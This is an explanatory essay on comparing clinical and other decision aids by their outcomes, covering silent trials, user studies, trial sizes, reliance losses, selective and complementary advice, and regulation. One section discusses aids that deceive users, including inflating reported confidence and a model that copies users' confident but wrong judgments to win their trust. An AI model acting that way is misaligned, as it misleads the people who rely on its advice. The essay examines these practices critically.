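Barbara Mellers, who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, argued at a National Academies workshop that agencies need a numerical measure of accuracy to judge new analytic tools. Forecasts of what will happen if the government does nothing would make such a measure fairer, but nobody can score them directly once the government has acted. IARPA ran a research programme on such forecasts from 2017 to 2021. Agencies can more easily score forecasts of events that their government has little power to influence, such as the result of a foreign election, but an analyst who is good at those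 may not be as good at warning of an attack.

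## Choosing which system to field by its outcomes

A hospital or company choosing between two aids can compare the outcomes they lead to. It can measure each aid's accuracy on the organization's own cases, then test how well staff use the advice, and finally assign the aids at random and record the outcomes of each.

### From silent running to a randomised trial

In a silent trial, an aid runs on live cases but the people making decisions don't see its output. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. Silent trials can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. The developers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was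 blocked, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91. An organisation should therefore run both aids silently on the same local cases before it relies on a published ranking.

A silent trial can't show what people will do with the advice. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) warns that success in a silent trial does not by itself justify live use. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) calls for a separate comparison to measure benefits and unnecessary follow-up.

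The next step is a user study, in which staff make a decision on each case, consult an aid and can then revise their answer. The study would use past cases, so no patient is at risk. The organisation would randomly assign staff to one aid or the other and give everyone the same cases. These would include some that the aids got wrong in the silent trial, because real errors are a better test than planted ones. Singapore General Hospital came close to such a study with a chatbot that answers questions about preparing patients for surgery. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) reports that five nurses and five junior doctors had to finalise each decision before they could consult the chatbot. A user study would also let staff revise their decisions afterwards.

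Staff in a user study have to look at the advice, so only a trial in normal work can measure adoption. Randomising individual patients requires the fewest cases, but a clinician who uses both aids may apply what they learned from one while using the other. Randomising clinicians reduces this problem, and randomising whole teams or sites reduces it further, but there are fewer sites to compare and they may differ in many ways. An organisation that plans to replace its old aid everywhere can switch sites in random order, but it must separate the new aid's effect from the effects of other changes during the rollout.

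### Count every eligible case

Suppose 10% of cases end badly when nobody uses an aid. Aid A prevents six bad outcomes per 100 uses, but staff use it in only 20% of cases. Aid B prevents three per 100 uses, and staff use it in 60% of cases.

| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per 10,000 eligible cases | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Bad outcomes when staff use the aid | 4% | 7% |
| Bad outcomes prevented per 10,000 eligible cases | 120 | 180 |
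| Bad outcomes in all eligible cases | 8.8% | 8.2% |

Aid B does more good overall, but anyone who looked only at the cases where the aids were used would see 4% for B and 7% for A, and choose A. Counting only those cases makes an unpopular aid look better than it is, because it leaves out the 8,000 cases in which the aid had no effect.

Counting only the cases in which staff used an aid can also distort the apparent benefit of each use. The few people who open A may be unusually careful, or may open it mainly for easy cases. Randomisation makes the two groups of eligible cases comparable, but not the cases in which staff chose to use an aid. The organisation should therefore use its ordinary records, not the aid's log, to identify eligible cases, such as every visit for a cough.

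B leads now, but A would match it if staff used A in 30% of cases, and would prevent 360 bad outcomes per 10,000 cases if they used it in 60%. This assumes A would help as much in the extra cases, which may be too optimistic if staff already use it where it helps most. Even so, the organisation should find out why staff don't open A before it buys B.

Confirming B's lead in a trial would take a very large number of cases. The usual formula for the number in each group is:

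n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of bad outcomes, and the constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For rates of 8.8% and 8.2%, n is about 34,000.

That number is right only if every case is independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. To allow for this, statisticians multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per clinician and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. If m is 100 and ρ is 0.01, each group needs about 67,500 cases from 675 clinicians. If the organisation randomises sites with 1,000 cases each and ρ is the same, each group needs about 373 sites. The trial of patient outcomes at Penda Health had 103 clinicians in total.

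Comparing either aid with no aid takes far fewer cases, about 9,300 per group for A and 4,000 for B before allowing for clustering. A developer can therefore show that its product beats usual care for a fraction of what it would cost to show that it beats a rival, which helps explain why direct trials are so rare. Evidence from after a product's launch is also scarce. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found studies comparing the eye-screening system EyeArt with rival systems, for example, but no published evidence on its performance after launch.

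### Cheaper measures and their risks

Organisations can run a smaller or shorter trial by measuring something that happens more often or sooner than the final outcome. For example, a trial needs only about 1,500 cases per group, before adjusting for clustering, to detect a fall in diagnostic errors from 40% of visits to 35%. *AI as an intervention* also suggests off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened if decisions had been made differently. This works only if staff made different decisions in similar cases and the records include the important reasons for those decisions.

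Improving an intermediate measure may not improve the outcome. In the trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled, more patients got the recommended care, but clinical results barely improved. An intermediate measure can also make the worse aid look better. For example, a sepsis aid that raises more alarms may get antibiotics to patients faster, partly by causing doctors to treat people who don't have an infection. The organisation should therefore measure unnecessary treatment as well as time to antibiotics, and choose both measures before the trial begins. Acceptance rates and user satisfaction are especially risky measures, because an aid that just agrees with its users could score well on both.

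### Finding out why users lose accuracy

If staff make poor use of the more accurate aid, the right remedy depends on what they are doing wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of loss: *reliance loss*, which comes from following the aid too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

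To measure these losses, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal user who has the same information as real users and picks either the human's original answer or the aid's. They calculate this user's accuracy, R. They also calculate Rᵐ, the accuracy of an ideal user who has to follow the aid in the same share of disagreements as real users do. Reliance loss is R − Rᵐ, and discrimination loss is Rᵐ − B, where B is real users' accuracy. To compare experiments, they divide both losses by the most an ideal user could gain over the human alone or the aid alone, whichever is more accurate.

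In the earlier example, the user is right 70% of the time and the aid 80%, with independent errors. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, they disagree 380 times, and the aid is right in 240 of those. Suppose the disagreements are of two recognisable kinds. In 200 of them the aid is right 90% of the time, and in the other 180 it is right a third of the time.

| Users | Aid followed in the 200 reliable cases | Aid followed in the 180 unreliable cases | Accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
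|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 200 | 0 | 86.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 100 | 0 | 78.0% | 8.0 points | 0 |
| Confused | 140 | 60 | 79.2% | 0 | 6.8 points |

The cautious and confused users are about equally accurate but need different help. Cautious users may need to see the aid's track record or have a stronger incentive to use it. Confused users already follow the aid often enough, so they need help recognising when it tends to fail, for example from a more informative confidence score.

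Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI system, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the system too often, but this caused little of the loss. Most of it came from following the system on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the system's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss, so one remedy may not fix both problems.

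The method requires people's answers before they see the advice and assumes that they then choose either their own answer or the aid's, so it doesn't suit a sales forecast that a planner can adjust to any number. It also doesn't show whether confused users misjudge the aid or themselves. Its most important limitation for choosing between two aids is that it assumes people always consult the aid, so it can't measure what an organisation loses when they never open it.

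### Alternatives to the weaker aid

Before fielding the weaker aid, an organisation can try to get better results from the stronger one. The simplest way is to make it easier to use, for example by showing its advice automatically. Coaching also helped at Penda Health. However, when advice is easier to follow, so is wrong advice, and people can learn to ignore a stream of automatic alerts. Gérard Cachon, an operations researcher, recommends making the output easier to check, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*.

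**Selective advice.** The organisation can also show the stronger aid's advice only when it is likely to help. In Krass's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), the economist Alex Moehring describes an experiment with more than 225 radiologists and an AI system that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. On average, the system did not improve their accuracy. It helped them when it was confident but made them less accurate when it was uncertain, which suggests hiding its uncertain predictions.

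Selective advice also saves time. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) subtracts the effort of dealing with advice from the benefit of better decisions. If resolving 20 disagreements is as bad as one wrong decision, an aid that causes 100 disagreements must prevent more than five wrong decisions to be worth using. In the paper's simulations, an adviser that gave advice only when it was worth the effort avoided making experts worse off, while ordinary advisers sometimes did make them worse off. But no real experts used this adviser, and it needs data on how each expert makes decisions and responds to advice. Users may also take a lack of advice to mean that nothing is wrong.

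Training can help only if it corrects the mistake users actually make. Moehring told Krass that the radiologists gave the AI system too little weight, while people in a fact-checking experiment mainly overrated their own information. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised the fact-checkers' accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting them to give the AI more appropriate weight would have added only 0.1. Training can carry over from one aid to the next, but staff leave and may forget what they learned. Despite their training, the doctors in Pakistan scored lower when the advice was wrong.

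**Supplying what users lack.** Developers can train an aid to provide information its users don't already have. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested this with 1,083 people who decided whether to hire 25 invented job applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithms used only the applicant's personality type. Both affected whether an applicant was good, except that all applicants for engineering roles were good, which participants knew.

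The "predictive" algorithm gave the most accurate advice possible from personality alone. The "complementary" one ignored engineers when calculating its advice because participants didn't need help with them. This changed its recommendation for one of the five personality types and appears to have lowered its standalone accuracy from 76% to 72%. Two "triage" versions withheld advice on some applicants.

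| Advice | Decisions against the advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 19.7% | 76.2% |
| Complementary | 25.6% | 81.6% |
| Triage | 23.5% | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | 28.2% | 80.1% |

This is another inversion, with about 240 people in each group that received advice. People overruled the complementary algorithm more often than the predictive one, so higher adherence does not explain the result. Real users did no better with complementary triage than with the complementary algorithm, which always gave a recommendation, although an ideal user would have done best with triage. This is slight evidence against selective advice.

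The researchers knew exactly what participants knew, but employers rarely have that information about their staff. McLaughlin and Spiess propose training the decision aid on records of people's past mistakes instead. An aid designed around experienced staff could still fail a newcomer who lacks their knowledge.

An organisation can also let the system make some or all decisions without a human. In the fact-checking experiment, 2,000 US adults judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI system, GPT-4o without internet access, gave a probability for each statement.

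| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its probability | 74.9% |

The best results came from dividing the statements between the AI and people. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements left to them made a difference of only 0.2 points, which was not significant. This is consistent with Collins's view that people should stay out of some prediction tasks.

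However, the participants were members of the public checking politically neutral statements. Unlike them, a doctor can examine the patient again or order another test, and in medicine someone is accountable for a harmful decision. Automation also removes a person who might notice that the system has stopped working. If the kidney model had been making decisions when its accuracy fell to chance, it could have harmed many infants before anyone checked. An organisation that automates high-confidence cases should still have people review a random sample of them.

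### Does weakened advice deceive people?

Some ways of improving outcomes involve telling users something false. An aid that reports 95% confidence when its real estimate is 75% misleads a doctor who has to weigh that risk against the dangers of treatment. An adviser also misleads its users if it recommends a milder course than the one it calculates to be best and doesn't tell them. The system in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* could mislead people more subtly. One of its two models learns to copy people's judgments when they feel confident, even if they are wrong, so that they will trust the system elsewhere. A user could easily mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation.

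The benefit of exaggerating an aid's confidence may not last, even if, as a defender could argue, patients care more about getting the right treatment than about whether their doctor saw an exact probability. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of having their fact-checking AI exaggerate its confidence so that people would follow it more. Accuracy would be 74.7% if people took the exaggerated figures at face value. Once they learned what the figures meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% that people achieved with honest figures, because the exaggeration would have removed useful detail. The 74.7% and 73.3% are estimates from the data on honest advice, since nobody in the experiment saw exaggerated figures.

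Weaker advice need not be deceptive. Alibaba's software could openly recommend a larger box because it is quicker to pack, and a hospital can tell staff that it chose the less accurate of two products for its speed. One test is whether the advice would still work if users knew how the designers chose it. McLaughlin and Spiess's complementary advice seems to pass. They told participants how their algorithm made its recommendations, and the results were stronger among those who answered all the questions about this correctly.

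### When the users or the models change

The right choice for today's staff and models may soon be out of date. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their results would change if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They used a sample of 5,000 statements and assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they had with GPT-4o.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
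|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People who see its probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division between AI and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would make much better decisions with Sol, the more accurate model, than with GPT-4o. Giving people the final say on every statement slightly improved on GPT-4o alone, but with Sol it would score 3.4 points lower than the model alone. The true gap may be larger, because when the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

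A trial with 135,000 cases could easily outlast both models it compares. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues for trials in which developers can update a model under continuous monitoring. An organisation could also repeat the silent trial and the user study with each major update, which costs far less than repeating the whole trial. If it keeps a few randomly chosen teams on the other aid, it can continue comparing outcomes as staff gain experience. It should decide in advance what result would make it switch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how healthcare organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice, so there are few examples to copy.

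### What regulators require

Medical regulators in the United States and the European Union require some evidence about performance in use, but they generally don't require a trial against a rival aid. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many decision aids as medical devices, so their manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to them. For some imaging aids, the FDA also expects studies of how well clinicians read scans with the aid. But US law exempts some software for health professionals from device regulation if, among other conditions, it does not analyse medical images and lets users review the basis for its advice themselves. Developers can sell this software without showing the FDA how well people use it.

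According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, a US research ethics board must review even a silent trial and assess whether the software counts as a medical device.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence on safety and performance after a product goes on sale. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers must also monitor each system's performance throughout its life and design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must monitor their operation. A hospital could meet all these duties without learning whether its patients would have done better with a different aid.
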